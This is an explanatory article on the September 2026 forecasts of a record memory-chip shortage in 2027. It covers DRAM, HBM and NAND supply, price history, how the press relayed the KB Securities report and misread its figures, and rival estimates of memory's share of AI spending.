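# The September 2026 forecasts of a historic memory chip shortage in 2027

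## Memory chips and the shortage before September 2026

Memory chips hold the data that computers, phones and servers work with. The industry has swung between shortage and glut for decades. For about a year before September 2026, manufacturers had been unable to meet demand because builders of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) were buying far more memory than before, and prices had multiplied. That month the Korean brokerage KB Securities forecast that memory supply in 2027 would be the tightest in history. TechRadar and other technology sites reported this to consumers as a coming "historic shortage" of RAM.

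### What the chips do

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), sold in shops as RAM, is the fast working memory that a processor reads and writes while a program runs. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it regularly, as SK Hynix explains in the glossary of its 2026 share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1*. It loses its contents when the power is off. NAND flash, which device makers use for storage in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), keeps its contents without power.

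High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits right beside an AI processor. The maker drills thousands of microscopic holes through the silicon and connects the layers with vertical electrodes. According to SK hynix, the largest HBM supplier, this gives significantly more bandwidth (data moved per second) than ordinary DRAM. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM, including the DDR5 and older DDR4 in PCs and servers, the low-power chips in phones, and the memory on graphics cards.

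A PC needs one or two sticks of DDR5 and an SSD, while an AI server needs HBM for its AI processors, large DRAM modules for its central processors and big SSDs for storage. Its owner cannot easily cut back on any of them. TechInsights, in *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*, argues that less memory directly reduces AI performance, so buyers pay high prices. Fortune (2026) put the DRAM in a single AI server at roughly eight to ten times that of a traditional one. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, cited estimates that data centres would take between 50 and 70 percent of all memory chips produced in 2026, which would leave at most half for PCs, phones, cars and everything else.

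### Wafers, bits and prices

Makers build chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon, and measure a factory's capacity in wafers per month. The amount of memory produced also depends on the number of bits on each wafer, and McKinsey's *Memory*, an older article on the industry, splits capacity into these two factors. Bit growth is the yearly percentage change in memory supplied or demanded, counted in bits rather than money or chips. If wafers grow by a fraction *w* and bits per wafer by a fraction *b*, supply grows by (1 + *w*)(1 + *b*) − 1. For example, if a factory makes 5 percent more wafers with 10 percent more bits on each, its bit growth is 15.5 percent.

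The market research firm IDC expected about that much for 2026. Its *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) forecast supply growth of 16 percent for DRAM and 17 percent for NAND flash, both below historical norms. Most of the increase would have to come from *b*. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce wrote in *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) ("QoQ" is quarter on quarter) that makers would rely mainly on moving existing lines to denser manufacturing processes, because new factory halls take time to build. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a wafer on Samsung's newest DRAM process carries about 70 percent more bits than one on its older 1a process, if the share of working chips is the same. But DRAM density has only about doubled in the past decade, compared with a roughly hundredfold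 increase per decade when progress was fastest, so supply depends more on new factories than it used to.

Memory output is better measured in bits than in revenue, because revenue also changes with price. TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* (2025) puts DRAM makers' revenue at $31.63 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), which relays TrendForce's count, puts it at $154.73 billion in the same quarter of 2026, almost five times as much. If makers shipped about 16 percent more bits, in line with IDC's forecast, the average price per bit rose a little more than fourfold, which accounts for nearly all of the revenue growth.

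Memory chips have a contract price and a spot price. Makers and large buyers negotiate the contract price for a period, often a quarter, so it tends to jump in January, April, July and October. Jeong's *D-RAM and NAND Flash August Fixed Transaction Prices 'Stable'* describes a year in which the contract price of a standard PC chip rose 5 percent in January, 26.67 percent in April and 7.89 percent in July, and did not move in the months between. The spot price is what traders pay for small lots with immediate delivery. It changes daily, and in a shortage it can rise far above the contract price. In mid-August 2026 the spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip was $42.90, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026). The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *10年来最贵DDR4！均价163元创历史新高* (2026), gave a July average of $24 for such a chip. The site called this a spot price, but it is almost certainly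 the contract price, because it is far below TrendForce's spot quotations and close to earlier contract prices. Few chips sold at $42.90 because buyers and sellers could not agree, and TrendForce expected trading to stay thin all quarter, so the contract price is the better guide to what the industry was earning.

### Boom and bust

Patel and colleagues attribute the industry's swings to demand that changes from day to day while meaningful new supply takes years. TechInsights estimates that a new factory takes three to five years, and often longer, to go from groundbreaking to real output. SK Hynix began building its first factory at Yongin, in Korea, in February 2025 and expected to open the first cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses the machines, in the first quarter of 2027. Production starts only after the cleanroom opens.

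When prices are high, every maker has the money and the motive to build, and none controls what the others add. The new capacity then arrives at about the same time. By then the makers have spent most of the cost, so they do better to keep the lines running, even as prices fall, as long as a chip sells for more than the cash cost of making it. They also keep moving to denser processes during a slump, so supply can keep growing well into one.

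In the boom of 1993, Windows raised the DRAM in an average PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8. Demand outran supply with most factories running at full capacity, and gross margins at the leading makers rose well above 50 percent. Companies announced roughly 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996 alone. Prices then fell by more than 60 percent. More booms followed in 2010, in 2017–18 and during the pandemic, when worried customers ordered two or three times what they needed and makers could no longer tell real demand from panic buying. Patel and colleagues wrote that such booms have tended to peak and reverse within one or two years, but they expected the present one to be bigger and last longer.

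The busts are also why so few makers remain. DRAM is a commodity that buyers choose almost entirely on price per gigabyte, so a company with higher costs loses money in every slump and then lacks the cash to modernise. In 2008 the price of a common chip fell from $2.29 to $0.58, well below its cash cost of about a dollar, and the industry lost more than $8 billion in three quarters, as TrendForce (2009) reported. Governments in Germany and Taiwan arranged rescues. The industry still consolidated quickly, though one observer quoted in IEEE Spectrum (2009) had never believed it would shrink to two or three companies. Germany's Qimonda filed for bankruptcy after the 2008 crisis, and Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 and was taken over by Micron. Evertiq (2012) relayed TrendForce's view that Samsung, Hynix and Micron were now the three main players. According to McKinsey, the ten largest makers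 held about 80 percent of the market in 1995, while three held more than 90 percent in 2013. Newcomers needed up to $10 billion for a leading-edge factory, compared with $1.7 billion in 2001.

In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 39.4 percent of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 24.9 percent and Micron 23.3 percent, according to figures relayed by Evertiq. Their combined share was 87.6 percent, so CSIS's estimate that the three hold 95 percent of global supply looks too high, at least by revenue. The Chinese maker CXMT had 9.5 percent, up from 7.6 percent a quarter earlier. NAND flash is less concentrated. TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) reports that the five largest listed brands took in $68.87 billion that quarter, and that Samsung, the leader, took in $23.06 billion, or 29.3 percent of the market. These figures imply that the five together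 held about 87 or 88 percent, roughly the share that three companies hold in DRAM.

The cycle continued even with only three large makers. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip had fallen to $1.30 by August 2023, according to Asia Economy's *DRAM Prices Fall in August... DDR5 Expected to Rise in Q4*, and SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won that year. It earned 42.9 trillion won in 2025 and 40.3 trillion won (about $26 billion) in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and it was spending heavily on new capacity. Fortune (2026) noted in July that such spending renews the risk of a glut if demand cools.

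### How the shortage grew

Prices first rose sharply for DDR4, an older type of memory. The large manufacturers were cutting DDR4 production to make room for newer types, SemiMedia reported in *DRAM prices rise for fourth month as DDR4 supply tightens* (2025). The contract price of the 8-gigabit chip rose 50 percent in July 2025 to $3.90, its fourth steep monthly increase in a row, according to Asia Economy's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July*. Up to that point, the increases could still be explained by the normal phase-out of an old product.

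During the autumn the shortage spread to current products. Cloud companies ordered more servers, and in late October TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM contract prices from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent, in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). Although a third of the quarter had passed, the new forecast was still far too low. Contract prices rose 45–50 percent, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. In December, IDC attributed the shortage to memory makers shifting limited factory capacity from phone and PC memory to HBM and large server modules, which earn more.

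Demand broadened in early 2026 as AI companies shifted effort from training models to running them for users. Running models also uses general-purpose servers, so these companies wanted ordinary server DRAM in many sizes as well as HBM. They accepted steep price increases, and other customers did the same to be sure of getting any chips at all. *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) sharply raised TrendForce's first-quarter price forecasts, and *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast another large increase for the second quarter. *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a much smaller increase for the third. The table gives each increase over the previous quarter.

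| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, forecast | Conventional DRAM, outcome | NAND flash, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 18–23% | 45–50% | – |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | 93–98% | 55–60% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | about 60% | 70–75% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | quarter still running | 10–15% |

Compounded over the four quarters, these rises put the price of conventional DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 at 5.0 to 5.7 times its level a year earlier. This estimate uses the actual rises for the first two quarters and the forecast ranges for the other two.

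Shop prices rose by a similar factor. A 32GB kit of DDR5 cost around $100 in September 2025 and well over $400 in August 2026, according to PCGamesN's *RAM prices will stay high* (2026). Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, sampled shop listings in September 2026 and found such kits up 363 percent on average over the year, which would turn $100 into about $460, consistent with PCGamesN's figures. Larger kits rose more, with 64GB of fast DDR5 going from $240 to $1,300–1,400. In Europe, Max's *DDR5 RAM Prices Hit New Record In August 2026* (2026) reported that the site 3DCenter's index of DDR5 shop prices stood at a record at the end of August, when a 64GB kit the site tracks cost €1,093. SSD prices rose less. In Burke and colleagues' sample, 2-terabyte drives were up 137 percent with the fast NVMe connection and 183 percent with the older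 SATA one.

Price increases were slowing by the end of the summer, mostly because consumers were unwilling to pay more. TrendForce wrote in July that makers of PCs and phones were reaching the limit of what they could afford. At the end of that month, its *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026) described a stalemate between buyers and sellers of PC memory, with notebook shipments dropping sharply. TrendForce also expected smaller increases for server memory, but because long-term agreements already covered part of the purchases. Spot prices for NAND flash were almost flat, rising 0.39 percent in a week in mid-August.

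Supply had not caught up, however. Evertiq reported on 7 September that DRAM makers' inventories were at historic lows and that their shipments, in bits, were growing only modestly, with most of the added capacity going to servers. Deloitte (2026) did not expect the makers' new investments to yield output before 2029 or 2030. KB Securities was therefore forecasting that a shortage already about a year old would get worse. Contract prices were still rising at the time, though far more slowly than in the spring.

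## The KB Securities report and how the press relayed it

KB Securities released its report on Monday, 7 September 2026. Kim Dong-won, the brokerage's head of research, wrote it for investors and recommended the shares of Samsung and SK Hynix. Two Korean papers summarised it the same morning. Financial News gave the fuller account in *Shares Down 38%, but There Will Be No Supply Next Year* (2026). Kyoungeun Kim's E-Daily article, *Unprecedented Semiconductor Shortage Expected Next Year… Samsung INICS Corporation Is Severely Undervalued* (2026), covered most of the same points.

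### What Kim Dong-won forecast

Kim Dong-won expected the memory market to face "the tightest supply environment in history" in 2027, according to Financial News' English version. Neither paper reported any measure he used to compare 2027 with earlier shortages, such as those of 1993 or 2017–18, so the historical claim rests on his more specific claims about demand, supply and inventories.

He began with demand from the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He expected them to invest $1.3 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027, 60 percent more than in 2026, which implies about $813 billion for 2026. He wrote that forecasters were still raising the 2027 figure sharply because AI had begun to bring in revenue directly. Cloud companies now sell AI services, charge by the token (a small chunk of text), host other companies' models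 and offer agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. If the spending earns money, the hyperscalers have less reason to stop when memory becomes expensive.

He also expected memory to take a growing share of this investment: 14 percent in 2025, 40 percent in 2026 and 57 percent in 2027. These are shares of spending, so higher memory prices raise them even if the hyperscalers buy no more chips. Both papers reported TrendForce's higher forecast of 68 percent for 2027 alongside his. *2027년 추정치 상향 구간 진입* (이, 2026), a 1 September note from the Korean brokerage DS Investment & Securities, had already given TrendForce's forecast as a share of the large cloud companies' total capital expenditure, up from 47 percent in 2026. KB Securities' percentages refer to AI infrastructure investment, so the two forecasts do not measure quite the same thing.

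Because AI servers use conventional DRAM and SSDs as well as HBM, Kim Dong-won expected the pressure to reach the whole memory market. On the supply side, he said HBM4, the generation of HBM that makers are ramping up in 2026 and 2027, uses three times as much wafer capacity as conventional DRAM. At that ratio, a wafer moved from conventional DRAM to HBM4 yields about a third as many bits, and conventional DRAM loses the wafer's entire output.

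From this he forecast that demand growth, measured in bits, would exceed supply growth by more than 10 percentage points in 2027 for both DRAM and NAND flash. Financial News reported only this growth gap, not the growth rates themselves.

Last, Kim Dong-won estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix held fewer than ten days of inventory "as of the third quarter", which still had three weeks to run. Analysts calculate days of inventory by dividing the stock on hand by average daily shipments. He concluded that the market had gone beyond a recovery in demand, and that "an actual depletion of memory products available for sale" could become a real possibility in 2027. Factories would keep producing, but without inventory the makers could sell in any month only what they finished that month, and buyers who had not reserved supply might find none available. Much of the press coverage also described depletion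 as only a possibility.

### From Seoul to TechRadar

The report reached English-speaking consumers through Business Korea, a Korean business publication. The Chinese trade site 芯智讯 cited Business Korea's article early on 8 September in *三星、SK海力士库存不足10天，明年将“无货可卖”？* (2026). Wccftech, a hardware news site, then covered the article. Darren Allan reported on it for TechRadar on 10 September. His article, *The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage*, credits Wccftech with finding the story, Business Korea with the article and KB Securities with the underlying report.

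Kim Dong-won's report passed through three newsrooms before it reached TechRadar's readers, but the forecast in the headline came from one brokerage. Repetition made the forecast more visible without adding evidence for it. TechRadar had published much the same prediction two months earlier, from SK Hynix's chief executive, in *Next year will be the worst in the industry's history* (Allan, 2026).

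Allan's headline puts the words about a severe shortage in quotation marks, but they may not be Kim Dong-won's. Neither Korean paper attributes them to him, and two Chinese accounts disagree about the source of a nearly identical sentence. *库存不足10天，两大巨头告急* (2026), from 证券时报 (Securities Times), attributes it to unnamed analysts, while *韩国券商警告：三星电子和SK海力士内存库存降至不足10天供应量* (2026), from the news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press), attributes it to the KB Securities report. Business Korea may have written the sentence itself to introduce the story. "Historic shortage", the other phrase the press repeated, has a clearer origin. According to 芯智讯, Kim Dong-won warned that one could follow because AI servers would absorb server DDR5 and SSDs as well as HBM.

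TechRadar made a more serious mistake in the list of key points above its article. It reported that AI demand has already grown, with "infrastructure investments up 60% year-on-year to $1.3 trillion", but that is KB Securities' forecast for 2027. A reader who takes it as current spending overestimates the 2026 figure by 60 percent, and may also think that the investment behind the predicted shortage has already taken place. Allan, by contrast, understated the support for the inventory figure of fewer than ten days, calling it a "rumor" although a named analyst had published it as an estimate.

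The Chinese accounts differ mainly on the growth gap. 芯智讯 correctly compared the growth of demand with the growth of supply. So did International Finance News, whose text the portal 金融界 carried on 8 September as 金融界's *AI基建投资激增，三星、SK海力士存储芯片库存告急* (2026). But 财联社 and 证券时报 both wrote that demand itself would exceed supply by more than 10 percentage points. The technology site IT Home turned the growth gap into a "supply gap" of a tenth or more. The same portal had carried IT Home's text a day earlier as 金融界's *韩券商KB Securities：三星电子、SK海力士内存库存已不足10天* (2026), so it published two different forecasts from one report on consecutive days. The writers should have noticed the error from the unit, because percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, such as growth rates, and the amount by which demand exceeds supply would be given as a percentage.

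The financial site Wallstreetcn made the most errors. Its article by 卜, *韩国券商：三星、SK海力士存储芯片库存不足10天，明年或现史上最严重短缺*, also had demand exceeding supply by more than 10 points. It dated memory's share of investment a year too early, giving 14 percent for 2024, 40 percent for 2025 and 57 percent for 2026, and it moved TrendForce's 68 percent to 2026 as well. With those dates, most of the increase that KB Securities forecast for 2027 would already have happened. The article also says that one HBM4 wafer takes the capacity of three conventional DRAM wafers, but the factor of three applies to the wafers needed for the same number of bits. If a maker moves 10,000 wafers a month to HBM4, conventional DRAM loses 10,000 wafers, not the 30,000 that Wallstreetcn's reading implies.

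Several accounts also changed the explanation. Financial News described HBM4 as one factor limiting conventional DRAM, alongside broad growth in demand from AI servers. 芯智讯, 财联社 and 证券时报 all attributed the growth gap in both DRAM and NAND flash to HBM4. HBM4 cannot directly cause the gap in NAND flash, because HBM does not use NAND wafers. The forecast for NAND flash must depend on demand for SSDs and on how fast NAND makers expand.

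### A growth gap is not a shortfall

A shortfall is the share of the bits demanded in a period that supply cannot meet. It depends on both the growth gap and how well supply covered demand at the start. In a hypothetical market that starts with 100 units demanded and 100 supplied, demand grows 30 percent in a year and supply grows 20 percent, a growth gap of 10 points. Buyers then want 130 units but makers can deliver only 120, so the shortfall is 10 units out of 130, or 7.7 percent.

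More generally, if supply initially covers a fraction *c* of demand, and then supply grows by *s* and demand by *d*, the final shortfall as a share of demand is 1 − *c*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *d*). The table applies the same illustrative growth rates to four starting points. In each case, supply rises from 100 to 120 over a year.

| Demand at the start | Shortfall at the start | Demand a year later | Shortfall a year later |
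|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | none | 117 | none |
| 100 | none | 130 | 7.7% |
| 110 | 9.1% | 143 | 16.1% |
| 200 | 50% | 260 | 53.8% |

If demand grows 10 percentage points faster than supply, an existing shortage will get worse, but a market that starts with a large enough surplus will not run short.

The row that starts at 200 corresponds to Kim Dong-won's estimate in June that makers were meeting only about 50 percent of their customers' demand for memory, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix Have Only Risen Halfway*. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (30 July 2026) gave a far milder estimate for 2026, putting the DRAM sufficiency ratio, which compares supply with demand, at about −1 to −2 percent. Starting from that ratio, the illustrative growth rates give a shortfall of about 9 percent. Shortfalls of 50 percent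 and 2 percent can hardly describe the same market by the same measure. Kim was probably counting what customers asked for, which in a shortage exceeds what they need.

If supply and demand start in balance, the Chinese misreading gives a similar result. Demand 10 percent above supply means a shortfall of 9.1 percent, compared with 7.7 percent under the correct reading. But the misreading leaves out the starting point, so it makes a forecast of one year's change look like an estimate of the whole shortage.

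### Other forecasts for 2027

KB Securities and the research firm TechInsights both expected a long shortage. On 21 September Dan Kim, chief strategy officer of TechInsights, told a seminar at South Korea's National Assembly that people in the United States did not grasp how serious the shortage was either. Some there expected it to last a few quarters, but TechInsights expected it to last far longer, as 박 (2026) reported in *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*. He attributed the shortage to the rapid growth of AI demand, the years it takes to add factory capacity, and the number of wafers that HBM uses. Like Kim Dong-won, he thought demand would hold up because AI companies had begun to earn money.

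Dan Kim did not say when the shortage would end or how large it would be in 2027. He expected the United States to account for 97 percent of HBM demand in 2026 and nearly 70 percent of all DRAM demand by 2030. This concentration makes the forecast more fragile, because a change of plan at a handful of American companies would affect most of the market.

His forecast was independent of KB Securities. TechInsights sells research on chips and does not recommend shares. Its paper *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* makes its own case for chronic undersupply, and also states that HBM takes three times the wafer area of conventional DRAM. The setting still calls for some caution, because the seminar was about support for Korean chip and AI projects, and executives from Samsung and SK Hynix attended.

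Two days after the KB Securities report, Hyungkeun Ryu of Daishin Securities repeated his earlier forecast that the shortage would be more severe in 2027 than in 2026. Financial News' *Earnings Outlook Lowered, Yet “Samsung Electronics at 560,000 Won”* (2026) reports that world DRAM output should grow by a percentage in the low twenties in 2027, a supply figure missing from the newspaper's account of the KB report. If KB Securities assumed similar supply growth, a gap of more than 10 percentage points between demand and supply growth means that DRAM demand would have to grow by more than 30 percent. The illustrative rates above are therefore close to what the brokerages seem to have assumed for DRAM.

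Financial News also reported that a single customer had asked for more than 40 billion gigabits of HBM for 2028, compared with the 36.6 billion the whole industry expected to ship in 2026. Ryu warned that such requests tend to overstate real needs, and said the test would be whether they became orders and shipments. In a separate forecast, Daishin, another brokerage, also expected the same two shares to rise.

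Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*, had reached a similar view for the research firm Counterpoint on 2 September, five days before KB Securities published. He thought a gradual fall in prices was unlikely for at least a year and a half, or until about March 2028, because of long-term agreements, the binding multi-year contracts in which buyers reserve part of a maker's output. He held this view even though Counterpoint now expected DRAM capacity to grow 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, with the new capacity arriving more than six months earlier than it had thought. Spread evenly over two years, that growth is about 22 percent a year, close to Daishin's figure for output, though the two need not match exactly because the number of bits per wafer also changes.

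TrendForce's July forecast also predates KB's and supports it on DRAM. TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027. Several makers planned to open new capacity that year, but construction and equipment installation would delay meaningful output until the second half, and large volumes would come in 2028. Meanwhile, server shipments would grow faster than the 17 percent of 2026, with more memory in each server, and shipments of phones and notebooks would fall again.

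Unlike KB Securities, TrendForce expected the sufficiency ratio for NAND flash to turn positive in 2027, meaning supply would exceed demand, as new factories came into production and consumers bought less. KB expected demand to grow over 10 percentage points faster than supply. Both forecasts could be right only if 2027 began with a large surplus, but NAND flash was short in 2026, so at least one must be wrong. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reported that by the end of November TrendForce expected the supply of NAND bits to grow 25–30 percent in 2027 and prices to fall, while DRAM stayed short. If supply grew that much, demand for NAND flash would have to grow by more than 35 to 40 percent for KB's forecast to hold.

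On 20 July DS Investment & Securities (2026) forecast that the DRAM shortage would shrink, with a sufficiency ratio of −5.0 percent in 2026, −1.9 percent in 2027 and slightly above zero in 2028. It assumed that DRAM demand would grow 13 percent a year on average and that the makers would complete their expansion plans on time. If demand grew by that average in 2027, the model implies supply growth of roughly 17 percent, which is less than Daishin expected. So the forecast is milder because demand grows less than half as fast as KB Securities' growth gap would require, not because of optimism about new factories. By 1 September 이, at the same brokerage, expected memory prices to stay strong through 2027 despite a sizeable increase in bits, because AI investment was still rising.

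## Demand: AI spending and memory's share of it

The forecasts for 2027 differ more about demand than about new factories. Kim Dong-won supported his view of demand with two forecasts in dollars, that hyperscalers will invest far more in AI and that memory will take a larger share of that investment. But a shortage depends on how many bits of memory buyers want, so the dollar figures support his forecast only if the extra money buys more memory, rather than the same amount at a higher price.

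### Why an AI server needs three kinds of memory

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. The operator stores them on an SSD and copies them into HBM before the model can answer queries. The processor then reads weights from HBM again for every token it produces. Conventional DRAM could hold the same numbers but would deliver them too slowly, leaving the processor idle much of the time.

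The processor also keeps a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache. For every token in the conversation, it stores intermediate results from each layer of the model so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text to produce the next token. All the users on a server can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, which grows with every token.

For example, a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If it has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, the record grows by 80 × 2,048 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs about 33 gigabytes. DS Investment & Securities' *Higher, Better, More!* (2026) puts the HBM on a custom AI chip at 216–288 gigabytes in 2026, up from 96–192. A chip with 288 gigabytes has 148 left after storing the weights, enough for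 four such conversations at once. To serve a fifth, the operator needs another chip or somewhere else to store a record.

The nearest such place is the server's DDR5. While a user reads an answer or an agent waits for a program to finish, the system can move the record from HBM to DDR5 and bring it back later, which is often more efficient than computing it again. If the break may last for hours, an SSD is cheaper. Agents also use the servers around the AI processors. An agent repairing a program may call the model dozens of times, and between calls it runs tests, searches documents and writes files. The tests run on central processors, which use DDR5, and the documents and files are stored on SSDs. Training also uses all three kinds of memory, but a training run ends, while the memory needed to run models grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

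Kyoungeun Kim reported that TrendForce similarly attributed memory's growing share of spending to simultaneous growth in demand for server DRAM for central processors and SSDs for inference (running a trained model), in addition to HBM4.

This explains why demand is rising but not by how much, because operators can find ways to use less memory. For example, they can halve the size of the record by storing each number in one byte instead of two. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta told investors in October it expected to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Whether such improvements reduce memory purchases depends on how much more people use AI once it becomes cheaper to run.

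### Two forecasts of memory's share

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published on 25 August, two weeks before the KB Securities report, also forecast memory's share of capital expenditure (capex) by the major cloud providers. TrendForce expected this capex to rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. The table splits both firms' forecasts into memory, with its share of the total in brackets, and everything else. TrendForce gave growth rates but no dollar total, so its 2026 capex is set at 100.

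| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB Securities, total | $813 billion | $1,300 billion | +60% |
| of which memory | $325 billion (40%) | $741 billion (57%) | +128% |
| of which everything else | $488 billion | $559 billion | +15% |
| TrendForce, total | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| of which memory | 47 (47%) | 102 (68%) | +117% |
| of which everything else | 53 | 48 | −9% |

The two firms calculate memory's share using slightly different spending totals. In another release that month, TrendForce put the 2026 capex of nine companies at more than $886.7 billion. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expected them to spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, nearly 50 percent more. That growth rate matches the one in the release on memory's share, so the share probably refers to the same nine companies.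 If so, both firms' totals for 2027 are about $1.3 trillion, but their totals for 2026 differ by more than $70 billion.

Total capex also includes things that have little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex, by Fitzgerald's count, and much of the rest went to warehouses and delivery. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) also gives a figure of $1.3 trillion, but for a third group of companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX). The forecasts show a similar scale of investment, but because they cover different companies, they do not confirm one another's exact figure.

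TrendForce's forecast is hard to believe as it stands. It implies that cloud providers would spend 9 percent less in 2027 on everything except memory, including processors, networks, buildings and power. Yet TrendForce had said in July that server shipments would grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, when they grew 17 percent. Even if shipments grew by only 17 percent again, the companies would have to spend 23 percent less per server on everything except memory. TrendForce also wrote that expensive memory gives Nvidia more justification for raising its prices. The research firm Gartner (2026) expected worldwide revenue from non-memory chips to grow by 20 percent in 2027, from $717.9 billion to $864.4 billion.

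The cost of buildings also makes it hard for memory to reach 68 percent of spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment and 35 percent on data centres. Memory is only part of the 65 percent, so it could not reach 68 percent of the total at that split. Bank of America estimated that servers and network equipment make up 78 percent of the cost of an ordinary data centre, as 박 (2026) reported in *삼성·SK, 메모리 수요 걱정無?*. If memory took 68 points of that, 10 would remain for all the processors, circuit boards and network equipment. More expensive memory would raise the servers' share, so these splits could change, but both would have to change a great deal within a year.

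TrendForce may have set total capex too low. It wrote that cloud providers might have to raise capex further to buy the AI chips they had planned. If memory spending rose as forecast and other spending grew 17 percent, in line with servers, capex would rise 64 percent instead of 50, and memory's share would be 62 percent. TrendForce may also have overestimated what cloud providers pay for memory. They get part of it inside Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than the hyperscalers do, according to the Korean site Digital Today. An estimate that values every bit at the hyperscalers' contract price would therefore be too high.

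In KB Securities' forecast, spending on everything else rises 15 percent, which is more plausible, though still slightly slower than the growth in server shipments. The growth in memory spending is harder to reconcile with other forecasts. Counterpoint expected the whole memory market to grow from $1.09 trillion in 2026 to $1.52 trillion in 2027, with servers taking 56 and then 57 percent, according to Bloomingbit's *Nvidia’s HBM Push Opens Door to $1.52 Trillion Memory Market Next Year*. Spending on server memory would therefore grow 42 percent, from $610 billion to $866 billion. The hyperscalers in KB Securities' forecast would buy 53 percent of that memory in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, and all other buyers would have to cut their spending on it by more than half. TrendForce's 68 percent of $1.3 trillion is $884 billion, more than all the server memory in Counterpoint's forecast. Gartner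 expected a smaller memory market of $1,075.5 billion in 2027. KB Securities' $741 billion would be 69 percent of that market, up from 39 percent in 2026.

Deloitte used much lower shares, about 30 percent in 2026 and 36 percent in 2027, which it took from an April estimate by SemiAnalysis. For 2026, its share differs from KB Securities' mostly because it assumed higher total capex. Deloitte expected hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion that year, and 30 percent of $1 trillion is $300 billion, close to KB Securities' $325 billion. For 2027, the two differ on memory spending itself. At a 36 percent share, it would reach KB Securities' $741 billion only if hyperscalers' total capex exceeded $2 trillion.

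### Price and quantity

If memory has a share *m* of spending and its price rises by a factor *p*, while quantities and all other prices stay the same, its new share is *pm*/(*pm* + 1 − *m*). KB Securities put memory's share at 14 percent for 2025 and 40 percent for 2026. A fourfold price rise alone would take it from 14 percent to 0.56/1.42, or 39 percent. The average price per bit of DRAM rose a little more than fourfold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and Deloitte cited an expected fourfold increase in the cost of AI server DRAM for the full year. Hyperscalers did buy more memory in 2026, because they bought more equipment of every kind, but the jump in memory's share is not evidence that they needed more memory per server.

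How much higher prices add to hyperscalers' memory spending in 2027 depends on how many bits they can buy. TrendForce expected the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow 27 percent in bits. If hyperscalers' purchases of all memory grew at that rate, the average price would have to rise about 80 percent for spending to reach KB Securities' forecast of $741 billion, and about 71 percent for it to grow as much as TrendForce forecast. These estimates are rough because the 27 percent covers all buyers of server memory and excludes SSDs.

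Part of that increase had already happened by the end of 2026. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reproduces TrendForce's estimates of how much contract prices would rise each quarter.

| Product | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026, estimate | Q4 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server DDR5 | 93–98% | 53–58% | 13–18% | 3–8% |
| LPDDR5X (low-power DRAM) | 58–85% | 80–85% | 8–13% | 0–5% |
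| HBM4 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the midpoints of these ranges, server DDR5 ends 2026 at 3.7 times its price a year earlier and 21 percent above its 2026 average. If the price then stayed flat in 2027, buyers would still pay 21 percent more per bit than in 2026. The average price of memory would have to rise roughly another 48 percent to reach KB Securities' figure.

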